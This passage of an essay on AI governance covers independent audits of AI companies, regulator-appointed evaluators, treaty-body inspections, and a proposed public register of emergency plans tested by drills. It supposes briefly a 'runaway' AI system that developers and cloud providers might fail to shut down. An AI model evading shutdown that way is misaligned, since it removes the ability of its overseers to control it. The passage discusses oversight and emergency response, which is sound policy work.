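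Companies should do most of the daily safety work, because they know their systems and can switch them off within minutes. Someone else should check that work and decide what counts as safe enough. This requires expert evaluators such as METR, but the law should give them the right to inspect. Blumenthal wants independent audits of AI companies to be compulsory. A regulator could also choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on developers, so that a company could no longer drop an evaluator for publishing something embarrassing. But the regulator would need enough expertise to tell good auditors from bad ones.

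Legislatures should set the limits and the penalties. Treaty bodies are most useful when countries need to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement and inspectors have something to count. Member governments then have to act on what the inspectors find, and the effort to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons failed at this step.

Responding to an emergency takes non-state organisations, governments, treaty bodies and companies, and they need to divide up the work before the emergency begins. Mengesha proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for particular scenarios. Each plan would list the triggers for action, the steps the organisation would then take and the resources it had set aside.

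A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. For example, a developer might count on a cloud company to shut down a runaway system while the cloud company waits for a government order. Sensitive plans could stay confidential, but the authority would run drills, and an organisation that failed to keep its commitments could lose a deposit. Non-state groups could help write the scenarios, including ones that a company might prefer to leave out.
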